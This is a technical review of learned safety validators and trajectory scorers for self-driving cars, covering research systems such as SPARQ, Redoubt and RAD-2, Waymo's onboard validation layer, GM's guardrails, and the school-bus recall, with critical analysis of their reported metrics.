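Calibrating the alarm threshold on successful runs requires no examples of failure, which explains much of the method's appeal. But guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% takes at least 19 such runs, and a rate of 0.1% takes at least 999. The guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures. A score that raised the alarm at random in 5% of runs would satisfy it while missing 95% of failures.

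The calculation assumes that old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning shuffling them would make no statistical difference. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) makes this assumption for robot failure detection and found similar scores on familiar and new tasks. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that the guarantee does not strictly hold once a robot is in use, because conditions change and hardware wears out.

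*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) is stricter, accepting a threshold only if a statistical test shows that it meets two error targets at once. If no threshold passes, none is set. This method is more useful for a validator with a veto because it can reveal that the developers don't have enough data to support any threshold.

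### A network for plans made with faulty perception

Chakraborty's team at the University of Southern California and Nvidia built a network called SPARQ for a narrow case. When a car's perception system has missed a road user and another program has detected the error, SPARQ judges whether the car's current plan is still safe.

In the van and cyclist example, the planner proposes pulling out because the scene description omits the cyclist. A perception monitor then reports that something is probably approaching from behind on the left. SPARQ receives the scene description, the map, the plan, and the estimated position and speed of the missing cyclist. It classifies the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical.

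The Q in the name comes from reinforcement learning, where a Q-function estimates how well an action will turn out in a given situation. SPARQ makes the same kind of estimate for a plan but learns it from labelled examples. The team made about 1.5 million of them from the Las Vegas part of nuPlan, a dataset of real driving. For a typical example:

1. They pick a road user in a recorded scene and delete it.
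2. A rule-based planner generates plans for the edited scene.
3. A scoring program rates each plan in the original scene by seven rules, with collisions the most important, followed by leaving the road, traffic lights, speed limits, progress, and position and alignment in the lane.
4. A score above 225 makes the plan safe, a score below 150 makes it safety-critical, and anything in between is risky.

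The network then learns to predict the class from the edited scene, the plan and the state of the deleted road user. Its results therefore measure how often it agrees with the scoring program, not how often it correctly predicts a crash. The program assumes that other vehicles keep to their lanes and pedestrians walk at a constant velocity, so it can give the label "safe" to a plan that is dangerous only because someone swerves.

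Chakraborty and colleagues report 90% accuracy and 90% recall, both averaged over the three classes. Recall is the share of plans in a class that the network puts in that class. The table compares the network's results on safety-critical plans alone with those of three methods based on reachability. Two of these methods compute everywhere the missed road user could go and reject any plan that enters this area. The third assumes that both the car and the road user will steer towards a collision.

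| Method | Safety-critical plans caught | Safety-critical verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Reachable area, constant speed | 92% | 35% |
| Reachable area, changing speed | 99% | 30% |
| Both steer towards a collision | 94% | 23% |

SPARQ misses eight in every 100 safety-critical plans, while the reachable-area method with changing speed misses one, so the paper's claim that SPARQ beats reachability on all metrics is wrong for the plans that matter most. SPARQ does make fewer false rejections. Of every 100 plans it labels safety-critical, 28 are not, compared with 70 for the changing-speed method. The team acknowledges that the comparison favours SPARQ, because the labels use a model of vehicle movement that the reachability methods don't share.

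A validator with an average recall of 90% would miss ten of every 100 unsafe plans, and even 92% is low for a system that makes the final decision. These rates also apply to single plans, but after rejecting a plan, SPARQ picks a replacement from a batch of about 256 that it has judged itself. If many of them are unsafe, it has many chances to approve an unsafe one.

The network approves some unsafe plans, and the team reports that it also rejects 8.1% of safe ones. If a car used SPARQ on every plan and one plan in 10,000 was unsafe, then in every million plans it would block about 81,000 safe ones and catch 92 of the 100 unsafe ones. Unsafe plans should be more common after a perception fault, which is when SPARQ is meant to run. But Chakraborty and colleagues also propose it as a general safety filter, because it caught 96% of the base planner's unsafe plans when there was no fault.

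SPARQ judges about 256 plans in 24 milliseconds (42 hertz). The rule-based pipeline takes about 50 milliseconds to do the same, which would still fit into a 100-millisecond planning cycle. Halving the time is a modest benefit given that SPARQ misses 8% of the dangerous plans. A network like this would be more useful if its labels came from detailed simulations that take minutes per plan.

SPARQ's greatest weakness is that it depends on the perception monitor. In the tests, SPARQ received the state of the deleted road user, but a real monitor might report a vague position or nothing. If the monitor reports nothing, SPARQ judges the plan against the same wrong scene that the planner used.

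SPARQ is an early result, and the team left unfamiliar places and driving styles to future work. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), which cites SPARQ, addresses failures in unfamiliar conditions. Other developers have built failure detectors for vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), some detectors are trained on labelled runs, while others look for unusual patterns inside the model or inconsistent successive actions.

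### Redoubt

Wang, Zhou and colleagues presented *REDOUBT* at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. *REDOUBT* adds two modules to an existing planner. One detects unfamiliar scenes, and the other predicts whether the plan will lead to a collision or take the car off the road. The system does not need another program to report a fault.

The first module uses the planner's scene encoder, which condenses each scene into a vector. A technique called flow matching trains a network to move random points step by step until they are distributed like the vectors of the training scenes. Redoubt runs this process backwards from the vector z₁ of a new scene to a starting point z₀, and calculates how likely the scene is:

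log p₁(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u(zₜ, t) dt

Here p₀ is the distribution of starting points and u is the velocity at which the network moves a point. The integral corrects for how much the flow spreads the points out or squeezes them together. A low result means the scene is unlike the training data.

The second module learns from labels based on how close a trajectory comes to obstacles and whether it leaves the road, regardless of how familiar the trajectory is. A program covers the outline of the car with circles of radius r and follows them along the trajectory. When the centre of a circle is at a distance d < r from an obstacle, the program adds a penalty of e^(r − d) − 1. For example, if a circle has a radius of 1 metre and its centre is 60 centimetres from a parked van, the penalty is about 0.49. For leaving the road, the program uses the simpler penalty r − d. It labels a trajectory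 unsafe if the average penalty is above a set limit, and the module learns these labels with binary cross-entropy.

Redoubt counts a situation as safe only if the scene is familiar and the plan looks safe. A crowded left turn can therefore fail this test even if the training data contain many left turns.

The separation from the planner is less complete. Both modules use the planner's scene encoder, so if the encoder misses the cyclist, Redoubt probably does too. The final scores also include the planner's confidence in its candidate trajectories. Including it improved the results, but it lets the planner influence the system meant to check it.

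Wang and colleagues tested Redoubt with four learned planners on 19,685 nuPlan scenarios. They ran an open-loop test and two closed-loop tests, one in which the other road users ignored the car and one in which they reacted to it. They compared the violation predictor with an energy score, which uses only the planner's confidence. The table shows how many scenarios without a violation each method would flag to catch 95% of the scenarios with a violation, averaged over the four planners.

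| Violation and closed-loop test | Energy score | Redoubt |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, others don't react | 83.5% | 63.3% |
| Collision, others react | 83.4% | 58.0% |
| Leaving the road, others don't react | 79.6% | 54.1% |
| Leaving the road, others react | 74.4% | 52.8% |

Redoubt does better than chance, since a random score that caught as many collisions would flag 95% of the harmless scenarios. But a car that used it as a veto at this setting would reject more than half of its good driving and miss one collision in 20. The team suggests a more realistic use, which is to give the output to other safety systems as extra information, for example to prompt a human to take over.

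The team compared Redoubt with seven other detectors of unfamiliar scenes. They treated the more frequent half of nuPlan's scenario types as familiar and the rarer half as unfamiliar, and trained the planners only on the familiar half. When the detectors accepted 95% of familiar scenes, Redoubt also accepted 61.5% of unfamiliar ones in the reactive test, while the best of the others accepted 74.4%.

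The paper's most prominent result is that the combined system finds 90.5% of potentially unsafe scenarios. But this figure counts every unfamiliar scene as unsafe, even if the planner handles it without a violation. Such scenes contribute 10.7 percentage points to the total, while violations in familiar scenes contribute only 1.2. The team also gives no false-alarm rate for the combined test, which matters because a system could find 100% of unsafe scenarios by flagging every scenario.

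### Unfamiliar scenes and unsafe plans

Redoubt relies on the assumption that an unfamiliar scene makes a plan unsafe. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue against evaluating monitors on this assumption. A monitor is meant to catch a network's errors, and a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong outputs, whether or not the input is familiar, because familiarity is an unreliable guide to correctness. In its example, an image classifier labels about 94% of its test images correctly, and it still labels about 80% correctly when they are made much brighter. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would block four correct answers for each error it caught. If it accepted every normal image, it would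 let through the errors on about six in every 100. It is also unclear how bright an image must be to count as unfamiliar, whereas anyone with the correct labels can count errors.

A driving scene can be unfamiliar without being dangerous, and dangerous without being unfamiliar. An empty street under an unusual pink sky may be unlike anything in the training data and still be perfectly safe to drive along. Pulling out when a cyclist is behind a stopped van could kill her, even though the scene is common.

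A planner's own uncertainty does not reliably reveal danger. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested whether the outputs of simulated navigation robots predict collisions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the outputs scored between 0.30 and 0.67, while distance measurements from a depth sensor scored 0.76 to 0.83 in one of the test environments. In a driving simulation in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a monitor of the planner's uncertainty never triggered when animals crossed the road, but a separate check stopped the car until they had passed.

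A better argument for a veto in unfamiliar scenes is that the validator's own estimate may be worthless there. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats situations in which its learned model is highly uncertain as failures the robot must avoid. Its method kept a simulated vehicle safe more often than the methods it was compared with.

Under the cost formula, if a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false rejection and the fallback is harmless, the validator should reject plans in unfamiliar scenes when more than about one in 1,000 of them causes harm. The veto is therefore justified even if 99.8% of those plans are safe.

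A rejection becomes a bigger problem if the scene stays unfamiliar, because the car may be unable to move on and stopping there may not be safe either. The detectors are also imprecise. Wang's unfamiliar scenario types make up about 5% of nuPlan, or 50 of every 1,000 scenes. When set to accept 95% of familiar scenes, Redoubt would reject about 19 of those 50 and about 48 of the 950 familiar ones.

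A designer could use the unfamiliarity score to decide how far to trust the validator's probability, without rejecting plans on the score alone. In a familiar scene, the validator would apply its usual threshold. In an unfamiliar one, it would replace its estimate with the rate of harm measured in similar unfamiliar scenes and compare that rate with the risk of the fallback. Measuring this rate would require test data from unfamiliar scenes where the planner succeeded as well as ones where it failed.

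## Waymo's onboard validation layer

SPARQ and Redoubt are research systems tested on recorded and simulated driving. Waymo says it runs a validator in its robotaxis, which had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. It has publicly described this validator mainly in a few sentences across two blog posts.

In December 2025, Waymo wrote that a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies the trajectories from the generative model in its self-driving system, the Waymo Driver. In Waymo's August 2026 post, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, described an independent, AI-based system that checks every trajectory the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". That sounds like a full veto, although neither post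 uses the word.

Hand-written checks like SafetyNet's can enforce physical limits without AI. Traffic laws are harder to enforce, because whether a car must yield at a junction depends on who is coming and what they are about to do. A learned network could help there. Thirumalai mentions reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards and penalties, and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", but does not explain what either contributes to the layer. A large vision-language model probably doesn't check each trajectory, since the same post calls such models too slow for real-time control.

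Even if a limit or veto is called "hard," a network that judges whether the limit applies will sometimes be wrong.

### The layer and the Critic

Waymo says the Critic reviews the millions of miles its cars drive each week and tens of billions of simulated miles. It flags unsafe and illegal driving, as well as uncomfortable braking and clumsy turns. Waymo then generates a better alternative, trains the Driver on it and uses the Critic to check the result in simulation. Because the Critic reviews driving only afterwards, it can improve the next version of the software but can't stop a car from driving a bad trajectory.

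Waymo also reviews the whole Driver before major software updates and before it enters new areas or introduces new vehicles. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) announces twelve acceptance criteria for that review.

| | When it works | What it judges | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation layer | During the drive | Each proposed trajectory | That trajectory |
| Critic | After a real or simulated drive | Driving behaviour | Nothing on the road |
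| Readiness review | Before a release | The whole Driver | The release |

The Critic could still influence the validation layer through training, though neither post explains how Waymo trains the layer. The December post describes a loop in which the Driver is trained by reinforcement learning, using the Simulator and the Critic. If Waymo trains the layer in the same loop, the planner and the layer both learn from what the Critic flags as bad driving. If the Critic missed a dangerous habit, training would neither penalise the planner for it nor teach the layer to reject it.

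### What "independent" could mean

Engineers might call a validator independent if it has its own code, computer, sensors, perception software or training data. The December post calls the layer "separate" but does not call it "independent", and the August post does not define the term.

The December post describes the model that produces the trajectories. A Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into a description of objects and their meaning, and into embeddings, lists of numbers that other parts of the network can use but people can't easily read. A vision-language model interprets camera images of rare and complex scenes. Both feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces maps, and generates the trajectories and the signals for validating them.

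This is the structure of Waymo's large Foundation Model. The cars run smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and Waymo says it designed the onboard architecture to mirror this structure. The onboard software therefore probably has a decoder with the same outputs, although Waymo doesn't explicitly say in the post that the validation layer uses the decoder's signals. If the layer does use them, the risk of shared errors depends on what they contain.

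They might describe the scene, for example the predicted path of the cyclist behind the stopped van. The layer would then run its own test on that path, but it would still miss a cyclist the encoder had missed.

The signals might instead be judgements, such as an estimated collision risk for each trajectory. In that case, the decoder that proposes pulling out would also supply the evidence for approving it. If it wrongly predicts that the cyclist will brake, that error could produce both the dangerous plan and the low risk estimate.

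Alternatively, the layer may have its own perception, as Zoox's extra collision check does, and treat the decoder's signals as additional information. But Waymo doesn't mention a second perception system in its posts.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a validator misses 5% of its planner's unsafe plans when the shared scene description is correct, and all of them when the description omits the road user in danger. If one in five unsafe plans comes from such an omission, the overall miss rate is

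0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%

The validator's measured miss rate would be 5% in a test that always supplied a correct scene description. The dependence ratio is the validator's miss rate on unsafe plans from its own planner divided by its miss rate on unsafe plans from an independent source, and it could be almost five.

A validator that shares its planner's perception can still be useful. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Thirumalai says even the best AI models "still hallucinate". If a generative planner samples a trajectory that mounts the kerb, a validator can reject it because the kerb is in the scene description.

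Waymo's use of three kinds of sensor makes some errors in the scene description less likely. But the encoder combines the data from all three, so a mistake at that step could affect every component that relies on its output.

### Missing details and whole-vehicle crash rates

Waymo's posts give little information about the layer's inputs beyond the decoder's signals, and none about its training data, whether it runs on the planner's computer, or what the car does after a rejection. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo's cars have redundant computing and braking systems that can stop the car safely if the primary system fails. These backups protect against breakdowns, but a working computer can still produce a dangerous plan. BGR does not connect the backup systems with the validation layer.

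Waymo doesn't give the rate of false approvals or false rejections, or the number of vetoes. False rejections matter because needless braking can injure people. According to BGR, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. BGR does not link these injuries to the validation layer, and suggests that the software may have perceived obstacles that weren't there.

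The best-known evidence for Waymo's safety covers the whole vehicle, so it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes. In the December post, the company claims more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. A tenfold reduction could come from a planner with a tenth of the human rate of such crashes and a layer that never prevents one, or from a planner no safer than a human and a layer that prevents nine out of ten.

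Waymo could measure the layer's contribution by running the same planner in closed-loop simulation with the layer on and off, as SafetyNet's developers did with their hand-written checks. It could also simulate what would have happened if the car had driven each trajectory that the layer rejected on the road. Waymo's large simulator might suit both tests, but the two posts include no such results.

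### GM's shared perception

General Motors describes the sharing more directly. In *Compound AI* (2026), Pratik Agarwal, the company's director of onboard autonomy, describes a design with shared encoders that process the sensor data and a perception decoder that turns the result into a map and tracks of nearby objects. Both the trajectory generator and the "guardrails" can use these outputs. The guardrails act on the trajectories and cover physics, drivable space and safety margins.

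Agarwal presents this as an integrated design and doesn't call the guardrails independent. Waymo may have a similar design and describe it in stronger terms, but its posts contain too little detail to confirm that.

In GM's design, the planner also receives the embeddings, so it may have information that the guardrails lack. Suppose there is a mattress in the lane. The embeddings contain some trace of it, but the perception decoder doesn't list it as an object. The planner swerves towards the next lane, and the guardrails, which have no record of the mattress, reject the swerve because it leaves too little room beside another car. The rejection could then cause the car to hit the mattress.

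GM can also use perception outputs during training, for example to penalise the planner for collisions. If perception regularly misses a type of object, the planner may then not be penalised for hitting it in training, and the validator may not reject trajectories that would hit it on the road.

The company wants to build all its products from this one system, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars. A weakness in the shared perception could therefore affect the planner and the guardrails in every product. With driver assistance, a human is watching the road and may notice the missing cyclist, but a driverless car has no such check. Agarwal argues for the design without giving test results, so readers can't tell how often the guardrails catch an unsafe trajectory.

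### The dispute over end-to-end systems

A pure end-to-end system is a single learned network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands or a trajectory. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing such networks. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had found that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. He gave no figures, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo promotes also favour Waymo, which has years of testing and driving data.

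Axios reports that the three companies claim their systems reason like humans, but it doesn't quote them or include any argument from them against a separate checker. GM's article gives the technical case for end-to-end learning, even though Agarwal prefers a different design. An end-to-end network can learn from large amounts of unlabelled driving data. It also avoids the bottleneck created when perception software has to reduce a scene to a list of objects for the planner.

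A separate checker could block the planner's best decisions in unusual scenes if it has less information about the scene than the planner does. In an example from Waymo, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear. Waymo's vision-language model can recognise the danger and prompt the Driver to take another route or turn around. A checker that represents only objects and lanes would approve driving past the fire and might reject the U-turn.

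That is more a reason to design the validator well than to leave it out. "End-to-end" describes how the planner works, and a developer can still put a validator after it. Agarwal treats end-to-end systems with guardrails as a separate category, which he considers safer than pure end-to-end systems but still hard to inspect and validate. The label alone therefore doesn't show whether Tesla, Wayve or Waabi uses a validator.

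If the network produces a trajectory for the next few seconds, a validator can compare it with the predicted movements of other road users. With only a steering command, the validator has to infer what the car will do next, because a sharp left turn could be the start of an overtaking manoeuvre or a brief swerve around a pothole.

The validator also needs a description of the scene, which a pure end-to-end network does not provide. The developer can add a perception decoder to the planner's network, as GM does, or build a second perception system. The second option costs more, but it could make the validator more independent than GM's.

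### The school-bus recall

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a media report prompted the investigation. In the reported incident, a Waymo car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus close to children getting off, and drove around the bus.

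Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could register itself as obstructing the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

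The cars continued to pass stopped buses. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up students and asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

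Later that month, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four violations in Austin since the November update. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week and that he was confident they did so better than human drivers.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix. Waymo says it has significantly improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026.

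Neither the recall report nor the preliminary report on the Austin incident mentions the validation layer. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks Waymo for the cars' planned paths and an explanation of their decisions, but none of the twelve numbered requests refers to a validator. These documents don't establish that the incidents were false approvals. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal, and Waymo says its layer checks trajectories against traffic laws, but the documents don't show whether the layer examined these trajectories, what rule it applied to school buses, or whether it relied on the remote assistant's answer.

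Waymo's replies to NHTSA could contain this information, but they may not become public. In a separate investigation, into a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica, the public text of Waymo's reply includes NHTSA's questions, but the responses are blank.

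## Learned scorers that choose among many candidate trajectories

Researchers have measured learned scorers in far more detail than Waymo has described its validator. According to *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the strongest end-to-end planners all generate several candidate trajectories and choose the highest-scoring one.

Scorers and validators both judge proposed plans, but they differ in which errors matter most. A validator's typical error is the one it makes on an average plan, whereas a scorer that picks the highest-scoring plan out of hundreds tends to select the plans it overrates most, which the vehicle then follows.

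### Why the top score is usually too high

A scorer with no bias on any single trajectory still overrates the one it picks, on average, because a trajectory is more likely to be picked when the scorer's error raises its score. If ten trajectories are each worth 90 points out of 100, and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the ten scores average 90 but the highest averages 94.6. With a hundred such trajectories, the highest averages 97.5.

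More candidates still improve the chosen plan if plan quality also follows a bell curve and the errors are equally large for good and bad plans, though they improve it more slowly than they improve the best plan available. A larger pool becomes harmful when there are rare, large errors.

In a hypothetical planner, 98.9% of candidate trajectories are ordinary (worth 90, scored 90) and 1% are excellent (worth 100, scored 95). The remaining 0.1% would cause a crash, but the scorer gives them 98.

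| Candidates | Best plan available (average) | Chosen plan (average) | Chance that the chosen plan crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 96.3 | 87.2 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 36.8 | 63.2% |

The scorer is equally accurate in every row, and it badly overrates only one candidate in a thousand. But a set of a thousand candidates will probably include at least one that it badly overrates, and that candidate will get the highest score.

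Large errors of this kind are plausible in driving because safety can change abruptly between similar plans. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene where two requested end points 5 centimetres apart led to one trajectory with a perfect benchmark score and another with a score of zero. A network that gives similar trajectories similar scores will get at least one of them wrong.

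Training often leaves scorers weakest near the boundary between good and bad driving. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) points out that developers usually train a scorer on its own planner's proposals, which overlap heavily and are mostly free of collisions. The paper adds synthetic trajectories near that boundary to the training data and reports better driving as a result.

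### RAD-2

*RAD-2*, from Huazhong University of Science & Technology and Horizon Robotics, first trains a diffusion planner to imitate about 50,000 hours of human driving. In the standard setting, the planner turns 32 sets of random numbers into 32 candidate trajectories. The scorer, called the discriminator, converts each candidate into a vector, relates it to the map and the other road users through attention, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The system uses these scores only to rank the candidates.

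The discriminator learns by reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator. The simulator starts from a real recording and uses the numerical bird's-eye view that the perception network produced. When the simulated car leaves the recorded path, the simulator shifts and rotates this view to match, which takes much less computation than rendering new camera images. During training, the car follows each chosen trajectory for eight steps before choosing again, so the developers can trace a good or bad outcome to a particular choice.

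The safety reward depends on the worst moment of a run:

r = minₜ (Tₜ − T_max)

Here Tₜ is the time to collision at step t, and T_max is the furthest the simulator looks ahead. A second reward keeps the car's progress close to the human driver's. The training program then compares four runs from the same starting point and gives each run i the value

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the four rewards) / (their standard deviation)

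If Aᵢ is positive, training raises the scores of the trajectories chosen in that run. If it is negative, training lowers them.

The developers also used the same runs to improve the planner. When a trajectory led towards a collision, they kept its path but shortened the distance travelled to slow the car. When the car had fallen behind with nothing in its way, they lengthened the distance. The planner then learned to imitate the corrected trajectories.

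The best-known result is RAD-2's 56% reduction in collisions compared with ResAD, the same kind of diffusion planner trained only by imitation. In 512 simulated clips of 10 to 20 seconds each, ResAD collided in 53.3% and RAD-2 in 23.4%, or about 120 clips. The developers had chosen the clips by letting their pretrained planner drive with randomly picked candidate trajectories and keeping the dangerous cases, a selection that makes that planner look bad.

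The choice of baseline matters just as much. In a photorealistic simulator with 256 other clips, RAD-2 collided in 25.0%, compared with 50.9% for ResAD and 26.9% for Senna-2, a stronger planner. RAD-2's advantage over Senna-2 is about five clips.

The scorer accounts for only part of the 56% reduction. With the planner left unchanged, adding the trained discriminator reduced the collision rate from 53.3% to 33.7%. Further training of the planner reduced it to 23.4%. The discriminator worked better when it started from the planner's own weights. With random starting weights, the collision rate was 42.6% instead of 33.7%. However, starting from the planner's weights could also give the discriminator some of the planner's blind spots, which would make it a less independent validator.

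RAD-2 did not get worse with more candidates, at least up to 128. Going from 8 to 32 candidates reduced the collision rate from 27.5% to 23.4%. Going from 32 to 128 improved progress but left the collision rate at 23.4%. From 8 to 128 candidates, the share of clips in which the car covered its full route rose from 66.7% to 81.4%. The discriminator had trained on the consequences of its own choices, which may have corrected some of the errors that would otherwise lead it to choose bad trajectories.

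### The NAVSIM benchmark and its score

Most published comparisons of scorers use *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built from recorded driving. Its main test set has about 12,000 scenes. In each scene, the planner receives the sensor data once and outputs a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The test lies somewhere between open loop and closed loop, because the other road users do not react to the car and the planner cannot revise its trajectory.

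The benchmark grades each trajectory with the predictive driver model score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

All five parts range from 0 to 1:

- **NC** (no collisions) is 0 for a collision with a road user that the car caused, 0.5 for hitting a static object, and otherwise 1.
- **DAC** (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road.
- **EP** (ego progress) compares the distance travelled with an estimate of the furthest the car could safely have gone.
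- **TTC** (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever comes too close in time to a collision.
- **C** (comfort) depends on acceleration and jerk.

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. A trajectory that ends in a crash scores zero, however good the rest of it is. A perfectly safe and comfortable plan that makes 76% of the possible progress scores (3.8 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.9, or 90 points. The benchmark leaves out trivial or badly labelled scenes. In the remaining ones, human drivers average 95, while a car that keeps its speed and direction averages 22.

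An average PDMS is a poor measure of a validator, because ten plans that each lose 10 points through caution lower the average as much as one crash. A system can therefore raise its score by driving further while crashing more often. The later extended PDMS (EPDMS) also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, but it still combines safety and progress in one score.

### Larger pools and a second scorer

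Rao's team directly tested how a larger candidate pool affects a scorer's choice. They took the 64 highest-ranked candidates from each of six planners and added 960 more. The table gives the resulting changes in average PDMS, and its last column shows how much better two scorers chose from the larger pool than one scorer did.

| Planner | One scorer's choice | Best plan available | Two scorers instead of one |
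|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | −1.89 | +0.22 | +2.18 |
| iPad | −1.88 | +0.36 | +2.34 |
| Hydra-MDP | −1.75 | +0.49 | +1.85 |
| GTRS | −1.50 | +0.50 | +1.45 |
| RAP-DINO | −1.49 | +0.45 | +2.25 |
| ZTRS | −1.49 | +1.47 | +1.77 |

For every planner, the larger pool contained a better plan and the single scorer chose a worse one. The size of the pool only partly explains this. The team found 576 of the 960 extra candidates by searching for trajectories that the scorer, taken from the planner DrivoR, rated highly. Such a search is much more likely than ordinary sampling to find plans that the scorer overrates. It also gives the second scorer, from the planner ChainFlow, an advantage in the comparison, because nobody had searched for its errors.

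Other measurements show that better or larger pools can help. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), one version of a driving system raised the best candidate's PDMS from 96.94 to 99.77 and the chosen plan's from 93.24 to 94.75. The gap between the two scores grew, and the share of scenes with a score of zero rose slightly, from 1.84% to 1.89%. In *From Likelihood to Utility* (2026), going from 96 to 512 candidates raised the chosen plan's EPDMS from 91.80 to 92.74, but doubling the pool to 1,024 added only 0.05.

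Researchers disagree about whether planners or scorers need improvement more. In Rao's test, the best of the original 64 candidates averaged above 95 for five of the six planners, so the scorer appears to be the main problem on that benchmark. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* argues that the candidate set is often the limit, since perfect selection can beat a human driver. That seems to support the opposite conclusion, because if the pool already contains a plan better than the human's, the scorer is failing to pick it.

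A second scorer can help rank the candidates or act more like a validator. In one of Rao's experiments, the DrivoR scorer picked a replacement for the current plan, and the ChainFlow scorer could only accept or block that replacement. This improved the average by 1.21 to 2.03 points, nearly as much as using both scorers to rank the candidates. The two gains overlap, so they can't be summed.

The complete DriveTTO system searches for improvements around a planner's proposals and, at several stages, replaces the current plan only if both scorers predict a gain. It compares the candidates that pass by the smaller of their two predicted gains and picks the one with the highest value. Ranking them by the average gain instead, or by DrivoR's gain alone, changed the final PDMS by less than 0.01 points, probably because requiring both scorers to predict a gain had already removed most of the candidates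 that a better ranking would have avoided.

On the full test of 12,146 scenes, the planner alone produced 198 plans with a score of zero. DriveTTO repaired about 102 of them but introduced 41 new ones, so about 137 remained. In a set of 118 scenes, which overlaps with the new failures, the search lowered the score by more than 20 points. The planner's original trajectories averaged 92 in these scenes, and the replacements averaged 41. Both scorers had rated many of these harmful changes higher than the originals.

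The team also tried keeping the planner's original trajectory unless both scorers rated the finished one higher. Large losses fell from 118 scenes to 21, but repaired failures also fell, from 102 to 11; the two scorers could not reliably distinguish repairs from damage.

The search takes a median of 1.31 seconds, far too long for a 100-millisecond cycle. Rao and colleagues also chose its settings using the test scenes and say the gains need confirmation on new recordings.

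### A verifier for other planners

He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVer*, built a small network to evaluate a planner's trajectories without retraining the planner, and attached it to four existing planners. The network receives the camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and the planner's trajectory. It estimates whether the trajectory needs improvement and gives the direction in which to move its points.

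He et al. trained DriveVer on 14,000 NAVSIM scenes, each with 16 trajectories of varying quality. They labeled any trajectory that scored below 94.8, the average human score, as "needs refinement" and trained the network to predict these labels using binary cross-entropy. When the network's output exceeds 0.75, DriveVer shifts the trajectory slightly in the predicted direction and passes it on for execution; it has no way to reject a plan.

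The average score rose for all four planners, although several of the safety components fell:

| Planner | PDMS | No collisions | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 89.0 | 98.2 → 98.3 | 94.7 → 94.2 | 82.2 → 84.1 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 → 93.8 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 96.7 → 96.6 | 90.0 → 90.1 |
| AdaThinkDrive | 90.3 → 90.9 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 95.2 → 94.5 | 84.4 → 87.3 |
| ELF-VLA | 91.0 → 91.5 | 98.9 → 98.7 | 96.0 → 95.7 | 85.3 → 87.2 |

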